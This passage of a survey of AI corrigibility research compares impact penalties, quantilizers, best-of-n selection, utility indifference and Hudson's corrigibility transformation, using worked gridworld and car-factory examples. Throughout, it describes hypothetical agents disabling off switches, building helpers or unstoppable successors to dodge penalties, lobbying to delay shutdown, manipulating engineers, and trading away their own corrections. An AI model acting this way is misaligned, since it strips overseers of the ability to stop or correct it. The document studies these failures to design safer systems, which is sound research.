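Turner tested this version only in the off-switch gridworld. The agent disabled the switch when λ was at most 0.125, whereas the model-free agent with auxiliary rewards disabled it for every λ up to 1. Krakovna called one gridworld far from sufficient. She expected the agent either to do nothing or to simply maximise its reward, depending on λ, because the task and the penalty push the same quantity in opposite directions. She wanted a test in which an agent could do nothing, put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, or take over the world while putting it there.

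Krakovna also objected that the new penalty no longer covers side effects. In her example, an AI in a laboratory earns reward for designing viruses, and one of the viruses escapes and causes a pandemic. The AI is penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that makes it better at designing viruses, but not for the pandemic, which doesn't. Turner accepted that the approach was unsuitable for ordinary side effects and defended it only for extremely capable agents, for which power-seeking may be the main danger.

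Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the penalty protects people. It limits the AI's ability to get what it wants, whereas a catastrophe is a loss of people's ability to get what they want. Limiting the AI's ability protects people's ability only if both depend on how much power the AI has, and Shah doubted that they do unless the penalty is so heavy that the AI does nothing. Turner compared the rule to telling a factory manager to make paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether repairing a broken machine or making the staff work longer hours would count as an increase.

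Armstrong also found a way to defeat this version. Suppose building a helper takes N turns and is close to the best way to earn the main reward. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn before starting work if it is finished on time, and to start work immediately if it is finished a turn late. Either way, the helper starts work on turn N + 1, so at each stage the agent can earn as much after pausing as after continuing to build, and the penalty is zero. This resembles the second chance to disable the off switch, where the value of doing nothing already included the option of disabling it later.

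Turner agreed that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions at will, and that Armstrong's helper is one clear case. Turner still thought better definitions might solve the problem, and suggested that a randomly selected action could replace the null action. Turner and Armstrong both argued from constructions worked out by hand, and neither had trained an agent that could build a helper.

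### Doing nothing after setting something in motion

The null action specifies only what the agent does in one time step. Before the agent has built anything, doing nothing leaves the world free of its influence. Once a helper is running, the agent's influence continues even if the agent does nothing for the rest of time. If the principal presses the shutdown button and the idle agent obeys, the agent meets the first desideratum and incurs no stepwise penalty, but the helper keeps running.

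Holtman models helpers as physical processes that the agent can start. In one version of the car factory, the agent can build a second assembly line whose controller cannot process a stop signal, so the line keeps making petrol cars whatever happens to the agent. Naiff and Goel note that an agent could instead persuade a person to do the work. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that sends one persuasive message and then falls silent looks the same as one that never sent it, except at the step when it sends the message.

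This also limits schemes that raise λ after bad outcomes, as Overman and Bayati do. They build on AUP but allow any scoring function in place of attainable values, so a designer could use scores that do not depend on what the agent can do. But if the harm comes from a process the system started earlier, a higher λ makes the system less likely to intervene, and the cautious default action helps only if it includes stopping that process.

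With an initial inaction baseline, the penalty does count the helper's effects, because the baseline dates from before the helper existed. The baseline loses this advantage if the designer restarts it after each task reward, as Krakovna suggested for other reasons, because a helper running at the restart becomes part of the new baseline.

A commenter on Armstrong's post compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's young son breaks a vase, and argued that a robust penalty would need similarly detailed rules. Turner called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. That may be right for a measure that compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. But responsibility does matter for a stepwise measure, because once the helper is running, the measure attributes everything the helper does to the environment.

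## Random, averaged and fixed reference actions

Armstrong's helper defeats the penalty because the agent knows in advance which reference action the penalty will use. Any fixed reference action has this weakness, whether it is the null action or some other cautious move, because the agent can arrange for that action to serve its goal. A random reference seems to avoid the problem. It also means the designer doesn't have to decide which action counts as doing nothing. Turner, who suggested using a random reference, expected trouble only if the reference action systematically made the agent better able to earn its task reward.

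### One random draw or an average

A scheme can use randomness in two ways. It can draw one action b at random and compare the agent's action with that:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)|

Or it can compare the agent's action with the average over all N available actions:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − (1/N) · Σᵢ Q(s, aᵢ)|

Only the first step of the reference is random, because Q still assumes that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

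In the discussion of Turner's proposal, one participant suggested that the agent might exploit a random baseline by predicting which action would be drawn. It could then move to a state where that action is nearly the best one available. Turner's version of the penalty applies only to gains over the reference, so the agent could become almost as powerful as possible without being penalized.

Averaging leaves nothing to predict, but the agent can still use the helper to avoid most of the penalty. Another comment in the discussion pointed out that an agent with many actions can arrange for most of them to make the helper pursue the main reward. Suppose the agent can send any of 100 signals, and its attainable reward is 10 if the helper starts work and 5 if it doesn't. If one signal starts the helper, the average is 5.05 and sending that signal incurs a penalty of 4.95λ. If 99 signals start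 the helper, the average is 9.95 and sending one of them incurs a penalty of only 0.05λ. Programming the helper this second way is no harder, since it starts work unless it receives one particular signal.

Averaging also loses the stepwise inaction baseline's protection against interference, because no action is guaranteed to avoid a penalty. An agent with no task takes the action that leaves its attainable value closest to the average. If most of its movements would block a passing pallet, standing clear may incur a larger penalty than blocking it.

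### A reference that sometimes disables the button

In the two-step button example, the baseline depends on the probability q that the reference action disables the button. The attainable future reward is 10 if it does and 5 if it does not, so the baseline is 5 + 5q.

| First action | Total before penalty | Attainable future reward | Change from the baseline | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
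| Work | 7 | 5 | 5q | 7 − 5qλ |
| Disable the button | 10 | 10 | 5(1 − q) | 10 − 5(1 − q)λ |
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 | 5q | 5 − 5qλ |

The agent works if 5λ(1 − 2q) > 3. When q is below one half, this means λ must exceed 0.6/(1 − 2q). When q is one half or more, no λ makes the agent work. Working leaves the agent less able to earn future reward than the average action does, so a penalty on losses penalizes the agent for leaving the button alone. Penalizing only gains removes this penalty and lowers the threshold for λ to 0.6/(1 − q).

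| Reference action | q | λ must exceed, penalizing gains and losses | λ must exceed, penalizing gains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One of the three actions at random | 1/3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| One of ten actions at random, eight of which disable the button | 4/5 | No λ works | 3 |
| Disabling the button | 1 | No λ works | No λ works |

When q is 1, the baseline is 10, so the penalty on gains and losses is the same as under the starting-state baseline.

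In this example, a single random draw gives the same thresholds as the average, provided that the agent cannot predict the draw. If the agent can predict it, the agent disables the button without penalty whenever the drawn action would disable it, whatever the value of λ. With a uniform draw from the three actions, this happens a third of the time. Over ten independent decisions, the chance that it happens at least once is 98%.

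The average does even worse if the agent has a second chance to disable the button. As before, there are two working steps before the press. After the first step, the attainable future reward is 12 if the agent has disabled the button and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10.67. Disabling the button therefore incurs a penalty of 1.33λ, and working incurs 0.67λ. In the second step, working with the button intact incurs another 1.67λ. If the button is already disabled, every action leaves the same attainable reward, so the penalty is zero.

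The totals are 12 − 1.33λ for disabling the button and then working, and 9 − 2.33λ for working in both steps. No λ makes the agent leave the button alone, whereas with the null action a λ above 1.5 was enough. Disabling the button early lets the agent avoid later penalties, because its actions no longer differ in their effect on shutdown. If only gains are penalized, a λ above 2.25 is enough, but the penalty then does not discourage the agent from destroying things it might need.

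### How the designer lists the actions

The ten-action case might contain eight ways to disable the button, such as cutting its cable, removing its battery or gluing it in place. If the designer lists these as one action called "disable the button", alongside working and doing nothing, q falls from 4/5 to 1/3. The agent has the same abilities in both cases, but only one of the two lists allows a value of λ that protects the button.

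A designer could list motor commands instead of plans. Hardly any single motor command disables the button, so q would be close to zero. But comparing single commands has the same problem with second chances, because after almost any command the agent can still reach the button. The designer could also give little weight to actions that disable the button, but this requires knowing which actions those are, in which case the designer might as well choose a safe reference action directly.

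*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that choosing actions at random can fail to help an agent when most actions lead to a bad state. In its example, one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1. All the others lead to a state where a faulty signal reports a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one spends nearly all its time in the faulty state, since most random actions lead there too. If the agent instead chooses at random between the two states, it has an even chance of ending up in the good one.

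Choosing at random among high-scoring policies does not solve the problem either. If many routes lead to one faulty state, most of the high-scoring policies may collect the same false reward in different ways. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to get their reward from separate sets of states.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer draws its actions from a reference distribution instead of using the distribution to set the zero point of a penalty. Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the agent ranks the actions in the distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. The distribution might, for example, weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

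D(a) is the probability of action a under the base, and t is the share of the distribution that the agent keeps. If t is 1, the agent copies the base. As t approaches zero, the agent becomes more like a maximiser that considers only actions that are possible under the base.

The safety guarantee follows from how the agent samples. It discards everything below the top share t and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This multiplies each of them by at most 1/t. If P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

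P(a) ≤ D(a)/t

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one the designer has not thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under P ≤ (expected cost under D)/t

An agent that samples from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base, and one that samples from the top 1% at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected utility with the same guarantee. A strategy that took some action a with probability greater than D(a)/t would break the limit if all the cost lay in that action. The best strategy therefore gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

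In the button example, disabling the button ranks first, with a total of 10 before any penalty. If the base disables it with probability q, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction t does so with probability q/t, or with certainty if q is at least t. If the base chooses uniformly among the three actions, a quantilizer that samples from the top third always disables the button. If the base disables it once in a thousand cases, the quantilizer does so with probability 1% when t is 0.1 and 10% when t is 0.01. In this example the quantilizer is never safer than its base, and it reaches the limit on cost. A uniform base therefore gives no useful protection here, and the base must already leave the button alone nearly all the time.

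Everitt and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that chooses at random among states whose reported reward is high enough. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in a high-reward state once it gets there. If at most 0.1% of states report false rewards and high-reward states are plentiful, the agent's long-run average reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible.

They tested such agents on a grid of 25 squares with one faulty square, which reported a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good squares worth 0.9. Over 100 runs with four good squares, the quantilizing agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.01 for a standard learning agent. With one good square, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. The results varied widely between runs. The guarantee is based on the number of states, so it too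 depends on how the designer divides up the world. If a faulty state were split into many similar ones, they would make up a larger share of the states the agent draws from.

### What the bound assumes about the base

The bound limits how much worse the quantilizer can be than its base, but it doesn't limit the base's own expected cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilizing with picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution comes from and how a designer could estimate its expected cost. Lowering t seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

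Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the assumption precisely. The designer gives the agent an explicit reward and leaves out an implicit reward, which covers everything else that matters. The demonstrations in the base must make up for the omission, in the sense that the average implicit reward under the base is at least −k. If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed c, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

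(expected explicit reward) − k/t − c(1 − t)/t

If c is zero, the omitted considerations can only count against an action, and the result is Taylor's bound. If c is positive, good actions in the base can offset bad ones in the average. Suppose half the base's actions carry an implicit reward of 100 and the other half −100. The average is zero, so k can be zero. But if the explicit reward ranks the bad half higher, an agent that samples from the top half always gets an implicit reward of −100. MIRI mentions the same limitation, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

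Carey finds that under other assumptions, other policies give better guarantees than quantilizing. If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the explicit reward or copying the demonstrations. If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only copying them gives any guarantee.

Carey's experiments partly match the theory. In three simulations, of a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball table, agents trained to maximise a flawed reward exploited the flaw. The robot, for instance, was rewarded for leaning forward and leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than these agents in all three. However, they clearly beat plain copying only with the robot, and only when t was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than copying with the car and on the pinball table, even though pinball was the only task to which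 the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers had only samples from the base and only approximated the ideal distribution.

### Repeated decisions and successors

The bound applies to one decision. If an agent makes n decisions and samples from the top share t each time, it can be up to 1/tⁿ times as likely as the base to produce a particular sequence. With t = 1/8, two decisions allow a factor of 64, while a single draw from the top eighth of all pairs of actions allows only 8.

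If the costs of separate decisions add up, the factor of 1/t still holds for the total. But Taylor gives an example in which they don't. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs them as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the sequence could be the code of a dangerous AI. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post on multi-step decisions, gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy when costs are assumed to be independent.

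The chance that a quantilizer disables its off switch at least once grows with ordinary repetition. Suppose the base disables the switch once in 10,000 decisions and t is 0.1. If disabling the switch always ranks first, the quantilizer does it once in 1,000 decisions on average. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is 63%, compared with about 10% for the base.

A quantilizer might also build a successor that is not a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to pass on its own decision rule, which conflicts with the fourth desideratum of Soares and colleagues. MIRI answers that the agent will avoid delegating to a maximiser if such delegation would be bizarre under the base. The bound supports this answer for a single decision, since delegation is at most 1/t times as likely as it is under the base. But delegation might not be bizarre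 under a base taken from software engineers, who routinely run optimisers.

Random choice also does not remove the general tendency to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules its theorems cover. For example, suppose a quantilizer has a uniform base distribution over ten outcomes, nine of which leave the agent running, and the utility of each outcome is a random number. The top tenth is then the single outcome with the highest utility, which leaves the agent running nine times in ten.

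### Picking the best of several samples

Current AI systems use best-of-n sampling, which is closely related to quantilization. A model generates n answers, and a second model scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. The final answer must be among the n samples, so the probability of any particular answer is at most n times its probability under the original model. Best-of-10 sampling therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with t = 0.1.

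As with a quantilizer, stronger selection can do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which the true quality of the answers first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. A designer needs some measure of true quality to find the peak. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), this decline occurs when the scoring model is accurate only on typical samples. The paper proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers, about which the scoring model is uncertain.

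The same problem affects robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger values of n increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. It also tested random selection among 75 candidates, weighted towards higher scores. Very weak weighting lost most of the improvement over the original model, which completed 43.8% of tasks safely. No single setting was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of scoring error.

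These methods all rely on one base. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) instead uses k distributions, and the designer has to trust only s of them, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from one of the k at random and is more likely to accept it if even the s distributions that assign it the lowest probabilities still assign it a substantial one. The risk is comparable to that of the safest s distributions. If the algorithm rejects every output over a fixed number of rounds, it abstains. The guarantee counts abstention as safe by definition, so the designer again has to assume that doing nothing is harmless.

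## Rewarding the agent as if the button had not been pressed

Utility indifference compensates an agent for being shut down. It uses the agent's own uninterrupted behaviour as the reference, so the designer does not have to find a harmless default action or a trusted person to copy.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person who watches an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that planned to defect would normally try to seize the detonator first. If it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would not bother, because the plan is simpler without that step. A designer cannot set the two values equal by hand, since nobody knows how much the AI values defection. Armstrong therefore computes the adjustment from the AI's own utility function u:

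v(ω) = u(ω) if X = 0

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1

ω is one complete possible history of the world, and X is a chance event that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. E₁ contains the histories that match ω until X and in which X then comes out as 1. E₀ contains those in which it comes out as 0. U(E) is the expected value of u within E. The adjusted utility v averages U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀) over E₁, the same as if the explosives had not gone off. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X however likely the explosion is.

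Convincing the AI that the explosion is impossible would have the same effect on its choices. In the forum post *ai indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong objects that the AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs. It would still prefer to survive, so it might change those beliefs back.

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a button that people can press. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility, U_S a utility that rewards shutting down, and a the agent's action before the press. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives

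U_S + E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

In the two-step button example, an agent with this compensation gets 12 for working (2 now and 10 later), whether or not the button is pressed. It gets 10 if it disables the button or does nothing. So the agent works, and it would do so however large the later reward was. Adding a second chance to disable the button doesn't change this, since working in both early steps gives 14 and disabling the button in one of them gives 12.

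The formula also distinguishes a button from a loose power cable, which a penalty on attainable value could not do. The designer has specified only the button press as an instruction, so the agent receives no compensation if the cable fails. It expects 7 from working and 10 from securing the cable, so it secures the cable.

### When the press carries information

The formula has a flaw that appears when we add up the agent's expected utility. If action a leads to a press with probability P, the total is

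(1 − P) · E[U_N | not pressed; a] + P · (E[U_S | pressed; a] + E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a])

The two U_S terms cancel, and the total is E[U_N | not pressed; a]. The agent therefore maximises its normal utility averaged only over futures in which nobody presses the button. If it can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly, the bad futures drop out of the average. Researchers call this managing the news.

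Soares and colleagues described an agent that bets on a coin after building a small arm to press its own button if it loses. Holtman simulated a version of this in the car factory. The agent can build ten cars as usual or gamble. If it wins, it builds twenty cars, and if it loses, it builds none and the arm presses the button. If the agent gambles, the button stays unpressed only when it wins, so the formula assigns the gamble a value of twenty cars whatever the odds. The agent gambled at every chance of winning that Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7, whereas without compensation it gambled only at 0.7.

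Armstrong's original scheme avoids this because he recommended a quantum measurement for X. Nothing the agent does beforehand affects the result, so the result gives no evidence about how well the agent's plans went, whereas a person's decision to press a button usually does.

### Setting the button from outside

The causal version of indifference replaces "given that nobody presses the button" with "if something held the button up", written do(not pressed). Conditioning selects futures in which nobody presses the button, along with whatever caused people to leave it alone, while intervening fixes the button's position without changing those causes. If the agent loses the gamble, the arm pushes a button that will not move, and the loss still counts. The arm therefore doesn't change the gamble's value, which is twenty cars times the chance of winning, and the agent takes the gamble only if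 that chance exceeds one half.

Jessica Taylor describes a mechanism with this effect in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. A hidden three-sided die decides what happens to the button at time t. With a tiny probability ε, the die shows a and an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it shows b and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility is

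U = q · [X = a] · U_a + (1 − q) · [X = b] · U_b

where X is now the result of the die, each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, U_a is the normal goal, U_b is the shutdown goal, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. With q close to 1, this is a variant of utility indifference. The agent gets no utility from any future in which the button works normally. In the futures that do count, pushing the button or blocking it has no effect, so the agent has no reason to do either. It sees whether the button went down and pursues the corresponding goal. Before time t, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions, because it does not yet know which goal it will have.

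Taylor found two problems, both because the agent ignores almost everything that is likely to happen. One is that it accepts bad bets, since in the rare futures it cares about, the button's position is unrelated to what people want. Suppose a red light comes on whenever the engineers are about to press the button, and while it is on, someone offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the button stays up and costs 2 if it goes down. If q is one half and both goals value money equally, the agent gives the two outcomes equal weight and accepts the bet, even though it will almost always lose.

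The other problem is more dangerous. If the engineers push the button and it sticks, they may try to stop the agent with bombs. This is one of the rare futures that count towards U_a, so the agent has a reason to prevent the bombing, for instance by manipulating the engineers. Telling people not to use bombs when the button sticks would remove this incentive, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic. It would also leave people without their backup when the button fails.

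### Lobbying in Holtman's factory

Holtman tests indifference in a factory that runs for 25 steps. The agent can give up some production to lobby for the "stop petrol cars" button to be pressed later. The length of the delay depends on the agent's lobbying power, which is the number of steps by which one act of lobbying can move the press.

| Lobbying power | What the uncorrected agent does | When the press comes |
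|---|---|---|
| 0 | Builds petrol cars | End of step 6 |
| 0.1 | Lobbies once | End of step 7 |
| 0.5 | Lobbies from the first step | About step 12 |
| 1 | Starts lobbying at step 6 and continues almost to the end | End of the factory's life |
| 2 | Lobbies every second step from step 6 | Never |
| 5 | Lobbies every fifth step from step 6 | Never |

Holtman's correction pays the agent a single sum at the moment of the press:

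f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world at that moment. V_N(x) is what an agent with the normal reward could still earn from there, and V_S(x) is what an agent with the post-press reward could. Without discounting, an agent with nineteen steps left could earn 380 from petrol cars under the normal reward and 190 from electric cars under the post-press reward. The correction is 190, so the agent gets 380 after the press, the same as it would have without the press. Lobbying would lose it a car and gain it nothing. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the powers Holtman tested, from 0.2 to 5, and the press came at the end of step six.

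The formula of Soares and colleagues failed in the same simulator for a reason that Armstrong had anticipated. The simulated agent predicts perfectly, so just before the press it knows that the press will come. There are then no possible futures without a press, so the average over them is undefined. When Holtman set such values to zero, the agent again lobbied to delay the press. Holtman also tried dropping the conditions while still starting the calculation one step before the press, but this counted the cars from that step twice. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 under the normal reward and −18 under the other, so the double counting produced an unearned bonus of 36. An agent with a lobbying power of 1 or more lobbied for an earlier press to collect this bonus sooner.

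Holtman's correction starts from the state at the press and avoids both errors. In the gambling test, the corrected agent followed only the odds. However, it built the arm when the odds were good, because building it used no resources, so it caused its own shutdown when it lost. Holtman's remedy is to make building such an arm use up resources.

The corrected agent also plans as though the press will never come, even though it knows when the press will happen. At step six, it stopped production to build a line that makes twenty petrol cars per step, and the press came before it had used the line. It refused to pay for an improvement that would have raised its output of electric cars from ten to fifteen, because the improvement was of no use to it before the press.

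The term V_S creates another loophole, because the agent receives more compensation if an agent with the post-press reward would do badly. The agent can therefore build a device that reads the agent's reward function and sabotages electric car production if it detects the post-press reward. The device never activates in reality, where the agent keeps its original combined reward function, but it lowers V_S in the calculation. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. When this option was available, the agent took it and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman closed the loophole by revising the calculation so that such a device would find the same reward function in both cases.

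### Successors that ignore the button

The 2015 desideratum about building subagents is the hardest for indifference to satisfy. Holtman's agent could choose between two versions of the second assembly line for petrol cars, one that stopped when the agent sent it a signal and one that ignored such signals. The uncorrected agent chose the stoppable line because it foresaw that it would lose 2 for every petrol car made after the button press. The corrected agent was indifferent between them.

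Holtman restored the preference for a stoppable line by adding a second term. The agent loses 10,000 at each step where an agent with the post-press reward could not earn at least a set minimum from the current state. An unstoppable petrol line pushes those potential earnings below the minimum. Holtman notes that the term covers only what the post-press reward counts. A subagent that makes engines instead of whole cars could therefore run forever without triggering the penalty.

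John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in an online exchange that the design worked even for whole cars. He argued that until someone presses the button, the corrected agent behaves as if it will maximise the normal reward forever, so it should actively prefer a successor that ignores the button, since one that obeys would earn less of that reward. A defender of Holtman replied that the simulated agent was indifferent without the second term and chose correctly with it, and asked for a counterexample. Wentworth proposed one in which the agent makes a single choice at the start between building a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever and building one that switches to electric cars when someone presses the button.

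In Wentworth's example, the correction cancels V_S after the press, leaving the agent with V_N. With m steps remaining, V_N is 2m for the petrol-only machine but only m for the other machine, which detects the press and makes electric cars. Wentworth is therefore right that the agent without the second term prefers the machine that ignores the button. Holtman's simulation is also right, because its stoppable line waits for a signal from the agent, and an agent with the normal reward would never send it. The two examples differ in whether the successor responds to the button or to the agent that built it.

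With the second term, the agent chooses the obedient machine in Wentworth's example too, since the petrol-only machine incurs the penalty of 10,000 at every step and the obedient machine incurs it at only some steps. But the protection then comes from that penalty, not from indifference. Taylor's version gives a different result because it intervenes on the button instead of on the agent's reward. Both machines make petrol cars if the button stays up, but only the obedient machine does well on the shutdown goal if the button goes down, so the agent prefers the obedient machine as long as q is below 1.

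Wentworth made his objection while defending a proposal of his own, in which two decision-makers inside one agent can veto each other's plans.

### Changing what people want instead of what the button does

*Stop button*, a forum post subtitled "towards a causal solution", moves the intervention from the button to the person. The agent maximises

B_s + V_f

B is 1 if someone or something presses the button and the agent shuts down, and V is the normal utility. The subscript s means the quantity is calculated as if a person tried to press the button, and f means as if nobody tried. Both terms always count, whatever people actually want.

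The agent has no reason to block a press, because V_f is calculated as if nobody tries to press the button. It has no reason to press the button itself, because that would reduce V_f. It has no reason to influence what people want, because the calculation sets their wishes regardless of what the agent does. Unlike plain indifference, the proposal gives the agent a reason to keep the button within reach, because B_s is high only if a person who wants to press it would succeed.

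The author concedes several drawbacks. The agent might watch people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button. The threat of shutdown gives it no reason to please anyone. It would stop when told to but leave its earlier plans running, because B covers only the agent itself. It also has a slight reason to delegate, in case the button is pressed by accident.

The author suggested training the agent in simulations that replace the model of a person with a model of someone who either wants to press the button or does not. Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, objected in the comments that the agent could find out which kind of simulation it was in by frightening people and watching what they did. If they reached for the button, it was probably in a simulation where people want to shut it down. If they were terrified and still left the button alone, it must be in a simulation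 where people do not want to press it, and it could pursue V without worrying about shutdown. The proposal was meant to remove the agent's reason for manipulating people, but here the agent manipulates them to gain information.

The author replied that in training, people's wishes would never depend on what the agent did, so the agent would not learn that frightening people had any effect. Soares thought that a capable agent would learn how people behave from everything else it observed, and would treat their strange calm about the button as a clue. Once in use, it would also find that people's wishes did depend on its actions, unlike in training. Any guarantee based on training might then no longer hold.

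After several revisions, Soares restated the idea as a version he could not immediately break. The agent believes that a random process outside its control determines how much people want to shut it down at every moment. Its goal is to shut down if that desire ever passes a threshold, and to maximise V otherwise. Soares said this had "the core of a good idea", though he still doubted that the proposed training would produce such a belief. The author pointed out that, over a long enough time, people will almost certainly want to shut the agent down at some point, so the agent might as well press the button at once.

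The restated agent also has the betting problem Taylor described. It would agree to do something very unsafe for $100,000, payable only if nobody then shuts it down, because it believes its behaviour doesn't affect whether people want to shut it down.

### What indifference leaves out

An indifferent agent does not resist a press, but it will disable the button for a small side benefit. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives the example of an AI that finds another use for the button's physical or computational parts. In the two-step example, an agent that could sell the button for 3 would get 13 from disabling it and 12 from working. In Holtman's factory, the agent left the button alone when tampering reduced that step's output by 1%, but either disabled or pressed it when tampering raised output by 1%.

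The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. The definition in Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires that the AI want to preserve the switch, but the compensation formula does not give it that preference. Holtman tested a similar case in which the agent would lose the ability to make electric cars at step ten unless it gave up one car at step three. The corrected agent did not give up the car, and after step ten it could make nothing useful. The penalty of 10,000 also fixed this, but the designer has to choose the minimum that triggers it and know what a successful shutdown requires.

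The correction is not secure either. When Holtman added an outside party that offered free petrol cars in return for deleting the correction, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent held out until it was offered just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that with too large a penalty, an agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely dangers such as meteorites, and would give in to barely credible threats.

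*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference leads an agent to obey shutdown instructions, in a weak sense, if certain conditions hold. One is that any policy that is best when people let the agent continue also keeps them vigilant. Another is that the agent can still obey when the instruction comes, whatever it did earlier, and this includes stopping its subagents. The proof therefore assumes that the undisturbed policy already preserves human oversight, which is a large part of what corrigibility is supposed to provide.

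The undisturbed policy is also what the agent follows until someone presses the button. Holtman proves that before the press, the corrected agent acts exactly like one that has only the normal reward, apart from the effect of the added penalty. People may need to press the button because the normal utility function is flawed. Until they do, the agent fully pursues the flawed goal, and the compensation gives it no reason to warn them. Holtman acknowledges that in the worst case, people may not survive discovering the flaw.

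## Scoring actions as if every correction could be refused

Utility indifference compensates an agent for a correction it isn't allowed to refuse. In October 2025, Hudson proposed allowing the agent to refuse, but rewarding it slightly more if it doesn't. The proposal, called the corrigibility transformation, covers "updates", which include shutdown and any other change to the agent's goal. The principal must send updates through channels the designer specified in advance.

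The reference policy here is to pursue the agent's original goal and refuse every update. The real agent accepts updates, but the scheme scores each of its actions by how well it would work out for an agent that refuses them.

### The four steps

Let G be the original goal, with reward function R and discount factor γ. As in AUP, Q(s, a) is the attainable value of taking action a in state s, here measured under G.

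In the first step, the designer makes the goal short-sighted by setting the new discount factor to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts. The designer then sets that reward equal to Q(s, a), the predicted value of the whole future. The agent's behaviour does not change, because an action that protects it from updates still has a higher predicted value and therefore a higher immediate reward.

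In the second step, the designer gives the agent the option to refuse updates without penalty. Each action a now has two versions, a₀ and a₁. The agent refuses any update that arrives during a₀ and accepts any that arrives during a₁. Since it can already refuse without penalty, the agent has no reason to give anything up for another way of blocking updates.

The third step gives both versions the value of refusing, Q(s, a₀), which leaves the agent indifferent between them. The fourth adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

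R_C(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

R_C(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ

The agent receives δ for being willing to accept an update, whether or not anyone sends one, so it gains nothing by provoking one. In theory, any positive δ is enough, whereas the fixed reward after the button press in Holtman's car factory example worked at only one value.

Q also depends on what the agent is assumed to do later. If Q were based on the realistic prediction that a short-sighted agent will accept the next update, the agent would choose its present action to allow for that. Hudson therefore calculates Q with a policy, π**, under which an agent with the transformed goal acts as if it still had G, so it keeps pursuing G and refusing updates. If an update would also make the agent more capable, accepting it might serve G better, and the designer can then use the larger of Q(s, a₀) and Q(s, a₁).

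### The off-switch game

Hudson illustrates the scheme with a game in which the agent starts a task that the principal will want to stop. Finishing the task is worth U* to the agent and being stopped is worth 0. The agent can do the task directly, or first unplug the off switch, which lowers its utility by c, an amount smaller than U*. It also decides whether to accept a request to stop.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
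|---|---|---|
| Do the task and refuse | U* | U* |
| Unplug the switch and refuse | U* − c | U* − c |
| Unplug the switch and accept | U* − c | U* − c + δ |
| Do the task and accept | 0 | U* + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent does the task and refuses to stop. If the designer removed the option to refuse, the agent would unplug the switch. Under the transformed goal, the best choice is to do the task and accept. This beats refusing by δ and unplugging by c, so only the cost of unplugging, and not the bonus, protects the switch.

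In the two-step button example, an agent that refuses the press gets the same totals as one compensated under indifference, 12 for working and 10 for either alternative. An agent with the transformed goal therefore works and accepts the press, scoring 12 + δ. It still secures a loose power cable, because refusing a correction does not help against a power failure.

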